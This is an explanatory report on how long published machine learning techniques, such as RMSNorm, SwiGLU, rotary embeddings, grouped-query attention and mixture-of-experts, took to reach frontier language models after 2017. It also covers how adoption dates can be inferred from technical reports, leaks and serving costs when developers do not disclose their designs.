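# How quickly published machine learning techniques have reached frontier AI systems since 2017

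## What it means for a technique to reach frontier systems

In machine learning, programs learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers publish many new techniques every year for arranging a neural network, training it, or running it more cheaply. A few reach frontier systems, meaning the most capable AI models of their time and the products that run on them, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The question is whether, since 2017, techniques have begun to reach these systems within months of publication, and if so, which kinds.

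The delay usually cited for earlier decades is much longer. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an essay from 2016, compared the dates of well-known AI advances with the dates of the algorithms and datasets behind them. On average, the key algorithm was about eighteen years old when the advance came, and the key dataset was less than three years old. In 2015, for example, Google DeepMind announced software that played 29 Atari games as well as people do. It used a variant of Q-learning, a 23-year-old method of learning from rewards, and trained on a collection of games that had been available for only two years. Because the average covers only famous successes, it leaves out algorithms that nobody used and is a poor guide to how long ideas generally take to be adopted. It does suggest that an algorithm can go unused until something else it needs becomes available, which in these cases was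 probably data.

### How a language model works

Most of today's frontier systems are large language models. A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text, or token, is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives typical vocabularies of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. A common word like "the" is a single token, while "cryptocurrency" splits into "crypt", "ocur" and "rency". The model looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of often about 4,096 numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the last vector to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

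The design of the layers comes from the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The recurrent networks that then dominated the field processed a sentence one position at a time. Each step needed the result of the step before, so chips could not process the positions in parallel. A transformer processes all the positions of a training text at once. The larger model in the paper trained for three and a half days on eight chips and beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than two points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

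Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. One is attention, which brings in information from other tokens. For every token the model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then applies this formula, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens and dₖ is the length of a key:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The product QKᵀ scores how well each token's query matches each other token's key. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing too large when the vectors have many dimensions. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and each token's output is the weighted average of the values. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads; the 2017 model had eight per layer.

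The other part is a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here x is the vector, and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are parameters, or weights, which are numbers that the model learns in training. In the 2017 model, the first multiplication expanded a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048. The max function, an example of an activation function, then replaced negative numbers with zero, and the second multiplication brought the vector back to 512.

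A running sum connects the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each attention or feed-forward layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention heads copy information from one token's stream to another's. Because all layers communicate through the stream, an engineer can replace one kind of layer with another that takes and returns vectors of the same length, without changing the rest of the design.

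Two other facts about the transformer matter for later techniques. Attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length, which was manageable for the single sentences of 2017 but is a heavy load for whole books. The original transformer also had two halves, an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that generated the translation. Nearly all current language models keep only the decoder, in which each token can attend to earlier tokens but not to later ones.

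### The stages of building a model, and where techniques enter

Development starts with pretraining. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to make the correct tokens more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

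At that price developers are careful about what they change. A different way of normalizing the vectors (rescaling them to keep training stable), a new activation function or a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks, is part of the model's architecture. Such a change usually has to wait for the next pretraining run, and a bad choice can spoil the run. So developers try it on small models first. They can do this because performance follows fairly regular scaling laws. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Large Language Models*, reproduce the one that Google DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 on models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

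L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the model's average prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that would remain however large N and D became. A developer can use a curve like this to estimate a large run's error from small runs, but a technique that helps a small model may help a large one more, less or not at all.

Some techniques carry almost none of that risk because they don't change what the model computes mathematically. FlashAttention, for example, computes the same attention formula with less traffic between a chip and its memory. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and classifies 13 of them as more efficient ways to do mathematically equivalent work. Engineers don't have to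 train a large model to find out whether such a technique harms quality, and although they need many chips to test it, they need them only for a short time.

Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how the model behaves and reasons. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The rewards reflect people's preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and come from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Post-training also includes LoRA, which lowers the cost of fine-tuning by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. Much distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, happens at this stage too. All of these methods start from an existing model, so a developer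 can try a new one without paying for pretraining again.

Inference means running the finished model. Speculative decoding is an inference technique in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Such a technique can leave the large model's weights unchanged, which makes it easy to add or remove.

The stage at which a technique applies therefore sets a rough minimum on how long it takes to reach a frontier system. Some architecture changes must wait for a new generation of models, while a faster serving method needs only a software update. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at inference, and less from larger models. New methods for post-training and inference can reach frontier systems soonest.

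### When the clock starts and stops

Five dates can matter in a technique's history: when someone discovers it in private, when a public paper describes it, when usable code appears, when a frontier system first uses it, and when most new frontier systems use it.

Outsiders rarely know when a company first discovered a technique. The line between research and engineering has blurred, as Zhao and colleagues remark, and a technique may grow out of months of practical work with no clear moment of invention. Companies also hold papers back. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication, according to the news summary *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai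 CEO* (2025) adds that the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The company could have been using a technique from an embargoed paper for six months before anyone else read about it.

The public paper is a better starting point, if only because anyone can check its date. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), also provides some support for this choice, finding that most of the field's real advances arrived as methods in research papers. Even so, one paper can have several dates. Barnett dates rotary position embedding, a way of giving a transformer information about word order, to February 2021, when the first version of the paper appeared, but the journal version came out in February 2024. The wait until the Llama 3 report of July 2024 is 41 months from the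 first version and five months from the journal version.

A technique's first use and its general use can be years apart. *Citations Are Late* (2026) tracked architectures across 39,116 papers on language processing from 2013 to 2022. Recurrent networks peaked at 43% of papers in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022, while transformers rose from zero to 47%. The switch took about five years in the literature. Frontier developers probably moved faster, since the count covers the whole research field, including groups with small budgets and older code.

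These dates, together with the dates on which companies release their models, give four measures. The last row refers to closed models, which are available only through their developers' own products or programming interfaces.

| Measure | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| First-use lag | the first public paper on a technique appears | the first frontier system known to use it appears |
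| Default lag | the first public paper on a technique appears | most new frontier systems use it |
| Replication lag | one developer releases a new kind of model | a rival releases a comparable one |
| Capability lag | a closed model reaches a test score | an open-weight model matches it |

A writer could cite the same technique as proof that AI ideas spread almost at once or that they take more than three years, depending on which dates are counted. In an invented example, a university group posts a paper on a new technique in January 2021. The group's own code is slow, and nobody else adopts the technique until a second group releases fast, free code in September. A frontier model uses it in November. Other developers are in the middle of expensive training runs or doubt that the benefit will hold at their scale, so most new frontier systems don't have it until May 2024. The lag from the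 release of the fast code to the first frontier use is 2 months, the first-use lag is 10 months, and the default lag is 40 months. If the inventors had worked at a company that delayed publishing the paper for six months, the last two lags would be 16 and 46 months when counted from discovery.

Real cases vary at least as much. Barnett's list of innovations for DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024, includes warp specialization, a way of dividing up work inside a graphics chip, from a paper published almost eleven years earlier, in February 2014. It also includes multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, from a paper published eight months earlier, in April 2024. DeepSeek-V3 may not have been the first system to use either technique. A third item on the list is multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving form of attention that DeepSeek introduced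 in its own report on the previous model, DeepSeek-V2. The lag for this technique is zero when counted from the paper, but that excludes the time DeepSeek had already spent working on it.

### Why the lag matters for AI timelines

Forecasters use the term transformative AI for systems that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. If such systems depend on an idea that nobody has had yet, the time until they arrive is the time needed to find the idea plus the time needed to develop it into a mature system. If development takes decades, a breakthrough tomorrow would still leave a long delay and a good deal of warning, but if it takes months, nearly all of the wait is for the idea.

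The time a technique takes to reach frontier systems may have become shorter, because the leading developers already have huge numbers of chips, the money to use them, and many researchers who can test a promising paper soon after it appears. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the industry spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, which it would not have to do again.

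The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, estimates that research ideas take ten to twenty years to form before anyone can give a really solid laboratory demonstration. Then there is often a gold rush, with major tweaks to essentially the same idea every six months or so. Neural networks fit his account, since the first computational models of neurons date from 1943 but neural networks took over image labelling only from 2012. If Brooks is right, quick adoption since 2017 may mostly reflect the gold rush around the transformer. First-use lags are measured from a paper's publication, so even a long run of short lags would not show how slowly the next breakthrough was developing before its paper appeared.

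## How adoption is dated when developers do not publish their designs

It is often much harder to find out when a frontier system began to use a technique than when the technique was published, because most developers of closed models have kept their designs private since GPT-4. OpenAI published the size and layer structure of GPT-3 in 2020. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released with the model in March 2023, mostly covers capabilities and safety. The report describes GPT-4 as a transformer trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, and then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size and other details of its architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing competition and safety.

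Readers can still date a few techniques from what OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4. OpenAI reported that the model used human feedback by March 2023. It also reported, in its notes on the benchmark results, that testers used chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, on a set of school mathematics problems. That dates the testers' use of the technique, but not its use in any product. Outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence for nearly everything else inside the model.

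### Kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest

The best evidence is the developer's own technical report, because its writers know the design and link a technique to a particular model with a known release date. But if a report doesn't mention a technique, the developer may still have used it. The wording can also be too vague to match to a particular paper. "Reinforcement learning from human feedback", for example, covers several algorithms.

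The next source is later statements by the developer's staff in blog posts, talks or interviews. For example, Google described using speculative decoding in its products about two years after its researchers' paper. Staff are well placed to know what was used, but they often refer to "our products" without naming a model or a starting date. They also have an interest in showing that their inventions mattered.

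Hardware makers' remarks are less direct evidence. A company like Nvidia sells chips to developers and helps customers run large models, so its engineers may well know a customer's design. But they mention models mainly to show what a chip can do, and a typical or invented model serves that purpose as well as a real one. They can also repeat a figure they have read in the press.

A leak can supply details that nobody will state on the record, such as the number of layers. Outsiders usually can't tell who leaked them, whether that person saw the final design or an early plan, or whether two leaks came from the same source.

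Inferring a design from price, speed and output behaviour ranks last, although it requires no trust in anyone. Physical limits can rule out some designs quite firmly, but they rarely identify a single one because different designs can give the same speed at the same price. Researchers can sometimes establish a narrow fact about a closed model by testing it through its programming interface, but the company may change the model behind that interface, and researchers can learn little from its outputs about how it was trained.

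Estimates of training compute have the same problem. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates unreported compute from a developer's hardware and its use, or by counting arithmetic operations from the architecture and the training data. When neither method is possible, Epoch can compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. But either a better technique or more compute can raise a score, so the score alone doesn't show which the developer used.

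### GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model

The best-known case is the claim that GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) traces the rumour from June 2023, when George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 consisted of eight expert networks with 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the programming library PyTorch, replied that he "might have heard the same". OpenAI made no statement.

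On July 10 the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis published a much fuller account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), which cited "many sources" without naming them. The details were paywalled but soon leaked on Twitter and Pastebin. According to The Decoder's report on the leak, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which were used at each step. The leak also put the training data at about 13 trillion tokens and the training cost at about $63 million.

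The two accounts give nearly the same total but divide it differently. Hotz's eight experts of 220 billion parameters each make 1.76 trillion, and SemiAnalysis's sixteen of 111 billion make 1.78 trillion. Two of the smaller experts are almost the size of one larger one, so Hotz's account could be a garbled version of SemiAnalysis's. Chintala remarked at the time that people pass this kind of information around but don't want to say it aloud. The matching totals are weak confirmation because both accounts may come from the same gossip.

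Patel and Wong also argued from GPT-4's speed and price that the model must be sparse, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters for each token. To produce a token, the chips must read from memory every parameter that the token uses, which in a dense model is all of them. At two bytes per parameter, a dense model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, so producing 33 tokens a second, enough for a very fast reader, would mean reading about 67 terabytes every second. By their calculation, even eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can't manage this, and the practical limit on such a machine is about 300 billion feed-forward parameters. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on the older A100 chips, for six cents per thousand tokens. A sparse model that used two experts of 111 billion parameters each for every token would use 222 billion, which is under the H100 limit.

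This is good reasoning about a model with more than a trillion parameters, but OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size. A dense model of 200 billion parameters could also have fitted under the limit, so the speed argument supports the leaked design only if we already accept the leaked size. Price is even weaker evidence, because a company can sell below cost.

In a March 2024 keynote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a model labelled "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters, according to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024). Jim Fan, a research manager at Nvidia who had been OpenAI's first intern, then wrote in a post that "GPT-4-1.8T" could finish training in 90 days on 2,000 of the new Blackwell chips. Fan's post named GPT-4, which Huang's slide had not. But the leaked figure had been public for eight months by then, and Fan may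 have taken it from the leak. Windows Report noted that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the figure.

GPT-4 was probably a mixture-of-experts model. Several well-connected people said so, Nvidia used a matching label, and the design would explain how OpenAI could serve such a large model. The finer details are less certain. Accounts of the number of experts contradict each other, and the claim that two experts process each token comes only from the leak. Nvidia's label is evidence about the model's total size but doesn't help settle either detail.

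When Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, it said that the model used a mixture-of-experts architecture. It didn't give the model's size or the number of experts, so outsiders still could not reconstruct the design. But an official statement that a frontier model uses a technique is enough to date the technique's adoption, even without details of how the developer configured it.

### Treating a disclosure as a bound

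Even Google's statement does not show that Gemini 1.5 was the company's first product with the technique. A disclosure gives a latest possible date. Let P be the date of the paper, U the date of a company's first real use of the technique and D the date on which the public learns of that use. Then:

U ≤ D, and therefore U − P ≤ D − P

The lag an outsider measures, D − P, is an upper bound on the true lag. A disclosure that names a model gives a tighter bound, because the company must have used the technique before it released that model. If the July 2023 leak about GPT-4 is right, OpenAI was using mixture-of-experts by March 2023, when it released GPT-4.

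The estimated lag for mixture-of-experts depends on whether a leak is accepted as evidence. Assume that the technique dates from Google's Switch Transformer paper of January 2021, one of several possible starting points, and that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 are the only candidates for first use. If only official statements are accepted, the first use is Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, and the lag is at most 37 months. If the leak about GPT-4 is also accepted, the first use is GPT-4 in March 2023, and the lag is at most 26 months.

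Both figures are probably still too long, since a developer chooses a design well before it releases the model. Shortly after GPT-4's large training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final error with a scaling law fitted to models trained with the same methods on a small fraction of the compute. OpenAI must therefore have been training small models with those methods before then, and it still had to finish the large run, tune the model and test its safety before release.

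For a technique from outside the company, the paper's date is usually a sensible earliest date for U, so the true lag lies somewhere between zero and the measured one. The exception is a company that found the same idea independently and told nobody. For a technique invented in-house, the true lag can be negative, because the company can use the technique before publishing it. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on some papers would allow time for this. If a company begins to use a technique two months after discovering it and publishes the paper six months after discovering it, the true lag is minus four months. If the company first mentions the use a year after the paper, an outsider will record a lag of twelve months, which is sixteen months too long.

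### Whether developers are disclosing less

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. The average score in the newest edition, from December 2025, was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

Part of the fall in the average score comes from changes in the index. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same from 2024, 55 were new, and the team made several others harder. Four companies also entered for the first time. The project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists low scores for all four, with 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports dropped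 from 74% to 30%, so the team had to search for more of the information itself and may have missed some.

There are still signs of a real decline. Scores fell for seven of the nine companies assessed in both years, including drops of 14 points for OpenAI, 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral, although the new questions account for some of this. The new questions don't affect comparisons of individual disclosures. AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, and Wan and colleagues found that fewer companies than before describe the stages of training and the purpose of each.

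The criteria most relevant to dating techniques are the four about the model itself, which cover basic properties, detailed architecture, parent models and the cost of inference. All five developers with open-weight flagship models met at least three of them, including DeepSeek, despite its low overall score. Among developers with closed flagship models, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Amazon, Mistral and Midjourney met none, and Anthropic met one. A company that met none may still have revealed some techniques, because the criterion for basic properties requires a developer to disclose all of them, including size. A statement like the one Google made about Gemini 1.5 would not have earned the point.

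Stanford HAI found that 80 of 95 notable models released in 2025 came without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts for several of their largest models. Reported sizes have stayed near one trillion parameters for three years, probably in part because the data no longer include the biggest models.

The 2026 proposals for more openness would do little to fill this gap. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, asks companies to publish the compute used to train each model, so that outsiders can tell how much progress comes from more computation and how much from better know-how. Developers have not published this figure for any leading model on Ritchie's timeline, and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30. Published figures would help measure the combined effect of new techniques, but would not show which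 ones a company had adopted. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their compute. These measurements would not show when a company adopted a technique either.

### How the errors bias measured lags

Late disclosure makes lags look longer than they were. Dating techniques from open-weight models, which have detailed reports, can do the same if a closed model used the technique earlier and its developer did not disclose it. A false leak makes lags look shorter. For example, the 26-month figure for mixture-of-experts is too short if GPT-4 was in fact a dense model.

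Techniques that a company never publishes are left out, because they have no publication date from which to measure the delay. Companies have the most reason to hide the methods that give them the largest advantage, and they may also adopt those methods fastest. A list of published techniques could therefore make the leading developers look slower than they are.

Trends over time are harder to trust than single lags. Suppose adoption took 10 months in both 2021 and 2025, but companies disclosed it after another 2 months in 2021 and another 14 in 2025. The measured lag would double from 12 months to 24 even though the speed of adoption had not changed. Recent techniques introduce an error in the other direction. A list compiled in December 2026 can include a technique published in December 2025 only if some developer adopted and disclosed it within a year. Slower cases from the same month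 are not on the list yet, so the newest techniques will look fast whether or not adoption has sped up.

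## Normalization, activation and attention changes inside the transformer

Open-weight models show most clearly how the transformer has changed since 2017, because their developers publish the designs and anyone can check them against the code. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang et al., 2025) compares the original transformer with twelve later models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Ministral 3. Eleven of the twelve still alternate attention with feed-forward networks, while Falcon 2 runs the two in parallel. The models differ mainly in how their layers rescale inputs, which activation function the feed-forward network applies, how they represent word order, and how many keys and values they must store.

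### Normalization

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the numbers in the stream can grow or shrink as they pass up the stack. By Roitman's estimate, magnitudes in a 128-layer transformer without normalization would differ by a factor of 10³⁰ between the first layer and the last. Layer normalization, which Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2016, keeps them in range:

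LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in the vector x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry.

The 2017 transformer already had layer normalization, but applied it after adding a layer's output to the stream. Later models apply it to the layer's input instead. If F is the attention or feed-forward layer, the two arrangements are:

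Post-norm: x becomes LayerNorm(x + F(x))

Pre-norm: x becomes x + F(LayerNorm(x))

With pre-norm, the residual stream runs from the first layer to the last without rescaling. Training is more stable and works at higher learning rates than with post-norm, which needs a careful warm-up period in which the learning rate rises slowly.

The origin of pre-norm is unclear. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) traced it to a language-modelling paper by Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli, first posted in September 2018. But a later Nvidia paper credited GPT-2 and BERT, the GPT-2 paper credited earlier work on computer vision, and the most thorough analysis came out only in 2020. BERT is a doubtful source, since Budzinskiy and colleagues list it as post-norm. If the 2018 paper is the origin, the first-use lag is about five months, because OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019.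 By 2022 the large open models OPT and BLOOM both used pre-norm.

A recent experiment illustrates the risk of reversing this choice. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained a standard model of 1.2 billion parameters and 19 modified versions on the same 23 billion tokens, and scored them on twelve benchmarks. One version, HybridNorm, used pre-norm for attention and post-norm for the feed-forward network. It was one of the two best at 1.2 billion parameters, but at 3 billion, training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 in all three attempts, each with a different random seed. A developer who had tested HybridNorm only on the smaller model would not have seen this problem. The team did not retune the training settings for the larger size, which might have prevented the failures.

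RMSNorm is a simpler replacement for layer normalization. Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich proposed it in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019). It leaves out the mean:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

Before the learned scaling, layer normalization turns the vector (1, 3) into (−1, 1), while RMSNorm turns it into roughly (0.45, 1.34). RMSNorm skips subtracting the mean to save time. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), Zhang and Sennrich reported that the subtraction took noticeable computing time and contributed little to quality.

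DeepMind used RMSNorm in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model described in December 2021, and in Chinchilla in March 2022. Meta used it in *LLaMA* (2023). In the comparison by Budzinskiy and colleagues, every model up to 2022 uses layer normalization, and seven of the eight from January 2024 onward use RMSNorm. The default therefore seems to have changed in about 2023, roughly four years after the RMSNorm paper was published.

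Query-key normalization, or QK-norm, took even longer. It normalizes each query and key, today usually with RMSNorm, before the model multiplies them. Without it, queries and keys can grow during training until the softmax puts almost all its weight on one token, and the prediction error may suddenly jump. QK-norm limits the attention scores. If RMSNorm's scale γ is 1, a normalized vector of d numbers has length √d, so the score after division by √d cannot exceed √d, or about 11 for the common head size of 128.

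Alex Henry and colleagues proposed QK-norm in 2020, and Google used it in a 22-billion-parameter vision model in February 2023. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026), a survey of releases from early 2026, calls it "quite standard". Its benefit appears real but small. In the test by Zhao, Lu and colleagues, it raised the average benchmark score from 48.3% to 48.8% at 1.2 billion parameters and from 49.9% to 51.3% at 3 billion, although the larger comparison rests on a single run of each model. Cohere left it out of its Tiny Aya model in February 2026 because it can interfere with performance on long texts, according to a developer there who spoke to Raschka.

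### Gated feed-forward networks

Noam Shazeer of Google tried out several alternatives to the 2017 feed-forward network in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). The one that caught on, SwiGLU, uses three matrices instead of two:

FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊙ xV)W₂, where Swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The network computes two expanded versions of the vector, xW and xV, applies Swish to the first, and multiplies the two entry by entry. Swish is close to zero for very negative numbers and close to its input for large positive ones. The first version therefore acts as a gate that can leave each entry of the second unchanged, enlarge it or reduce it nearly to zero.

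Meta took the three-matrix feed-forward network in LLaMA from PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of April 2022. PaLM kept the full inner width of 4d, so the third matrix added parameters. Meta avoided this by narrowing the width to two-thirds of 4d, or 8d/3. Three matrices of size d by 8d/3 have 8d² parameters in total, the same as the two d by 4d matrices in the older network.

More evidence for SwiGLU appeared well before PaLM. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google, including Shazeer, tested more than 40 published modifications in one shared codebase. Most gave no meaningful improvement, but SwiGLU lowered the final prediction error of a 223-million-parameter model from 1.865 to 1.806 with the same amount of arithmetic. GeGLU, which uses a different gate function, reached 1.807.

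Nobody had a good explanation for the success of these variants. Shazeer attributed it to "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theory as poorly understood. Without a theory, a developer can't calculate whether a gain at 223 million parameters will hold at 540 billion, and has to pay for larger tests to find out. This may explain part of the 26-month gap between Shazeer's paper and PaLM. Seven of the eight models from 2024 onward in Budzinskiy and colleagues' comparison use SwiGLU, and the other, Google's Gemma 2, uses GeGLU.

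### Rotary position embedding

Attention by itself ignores word order, because the score of a query and a key depends only on the two vectors. The original transformer handled this by adding a vector for each position to the token's own vector. Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, instead rotates the queries and keys. It splits each of them into pairs of numbers, treats every pair as a point on a plane, and turns the point by an angle that grows with the token's position. At position m, pair i turns by m·θᵢ, where

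θᵢ = 10,000^(−2i/d)

The first pairs turn quickly and the last ones very slowly. If R_m stands for all the rotations at position m, then

(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_(n−m) k)

Position affects the score only through the distance n − m, so it has the same effect on two tokens three places apart at the beginning of a document as it does ten thousand tokens later.

Jianlin Su and colleagues at a Chinese company devised RoPE, which Barnett dates to February 2021. Google used it in PaLM 14 months later. Meta's LLaMA report credits GPT-Neo, a family of open models, for RoPE. Developers had not yet settled on one method in 2022. OPT still used absolute positions, and BLOOM used ALiBi, which lowers attention scores as the distance between tokens grows. In January 2024, *TinyLlama*, a report on a small open model, described RoPE as widely adopted. All eight models in the comparison from that month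 onward use it.

*TinyLlama* also suggests how several of these techniques became standard at once. Its developers copied pre-norm, RMSNorm, SwiGLU and RoPE from Llama. Meta had released a strong model with a documented design, so other groups could adopt the whole combination without retesting each part. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (November 2026) still uses a "Llama-style" transformer with the same four components as its test bed.

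### Storing fewer keys and values

When a model generates text, each new token attends to all the earlier ones. To avoid recomputing their keys and values at every step, the serving software keeps them in memory, in what engineers call the key-value cache. The number of stored values per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size

In the standard design, every query head has its own key head and value head. In multi-query attention, which Shazeer proposed in November 2019, all the query heads share a single key head and a single value head. This makes the cache much smaller but can reduce quality somewhat. Grouped-query attention, which Joshua Ainslie and colleagues at Google published in May 2023, is a compromise in which each group of query heads shares one key head and one value head.

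Mistral Large 2 shows how much memory this saves. According to Roitman's figures, it has 88 layers, vectors of 12,288 numbers, and 96 query heads but only 8 key-value heads. Dividing 12,288 by the 96 query heads implies a head size of 128. At two bytes per number, the cache for a text of 128,000 tokens takes about 46 gigabytes, compared with about 554 if the model had 96 key-value heads.

Meta used grouped-query attention in Llama 2 in July 2023, two months after Ainslie and colleagues published it. Nearly all the 2024 models that Budzinskiy and colleagues compared used it, so it became usual within about a year. By then the need was pressing, because companies were serving chatbots to large numbers of people and texts were getting longer. But the basic idea of sharing keys and values was three and a half years older, from Shazeer's paper on multi-query attention. Google used that earlier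 version in PaLM, 29 months after Shazeer's paper.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention saves memory by compression. From a token's vector x the model computes a much shorter vector c, and stores only that. It recovers the keys and values for each head from c when it needs them:

c = W_down x, k = W_K c, v = W_V c

DeepSeek published latent attention in May 2024 with the model that used it, DeepSeek-V2, so the first-use lag was zero. Nearly two years later, it was still not the default. In his survey, Raschka finds it in Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Ling 2.5 and the larger of two models from the Indian company Sarvam. GLM's developer, z.AI, switched to it only in February 2026, 21 months after the paper. Several other new models, including MiniMax M2.5, kept grouped-query attention, and Sarvam used it for its smaller model. Raschka notes that latent attention is harder to implement, and the main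 evidence that it gives better quality is still DeepSeek's own comparison from 2024.

### Lags computed from Barnett's catalogue

Barnett's catalogue of 36 pretraining innovations gives each one's publication date and marks whether Meta used it for Llama 3, DeepSeek for DeepSeek-V3, or both. The marks refer to the newest model in each series, but many innovations entered with an earlier one, as the LLaMA report confirms for RMSNorm, SwiGLU and RoPE. The marks are also incomplete, since Barnett marks RMSNorm and SwiGLU as used only in Llama, but DeepSeek-V3 has both. The table below therefore measures the time from publication to the first model in either series known to have used the technique, and adds an earlier model from another developer where there is one.

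| Technique | Paper | First Llama or DeepSeek model | Lag (months) | Earlier large model | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | October 2019 | LLaMA, February 2023 | 40 | Gopher, December 2021 | 26 |
| SwiGLU | February 2020 | LLaMA, February 2023 | 36 | PaLM, April 2022 | 26 |
| Rotary position embedding | February 2021 | LLaMA, February 2023 | 24 | PaLM, April 2022 | 14 |
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 | – | – |
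| Multi-token prediction | April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 8 | – | – |
| Multi-head latent attention | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 0 | – | – |
| Auxiliary-loss-free balancing (spreads work among experts) | August 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 4 | – | – |

The lags in the first column fall from more than three years at the top to a few months at the bottom, mostly because of how the catalogue is built rather than because adoption sped up.

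Meta's first LLaMA model dates from February 2023, so any technique the series uses from October 2019 must have a lag of at least 40 months, and any from February 2020 at least 36. The first three lags in the table equal these minimums, so Meta adopted all three techniques as early as the catalogue could record. By the same measure, the transformer itself would have a lag of 68 months, though OpenAI had built GPT-2 and GPT-3 on it years earlier. The catalogue ends with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, which limits the lag to four months for a technique from August 2024 and eight months for one from April 2024. Two of the recent lags equal these maximums.

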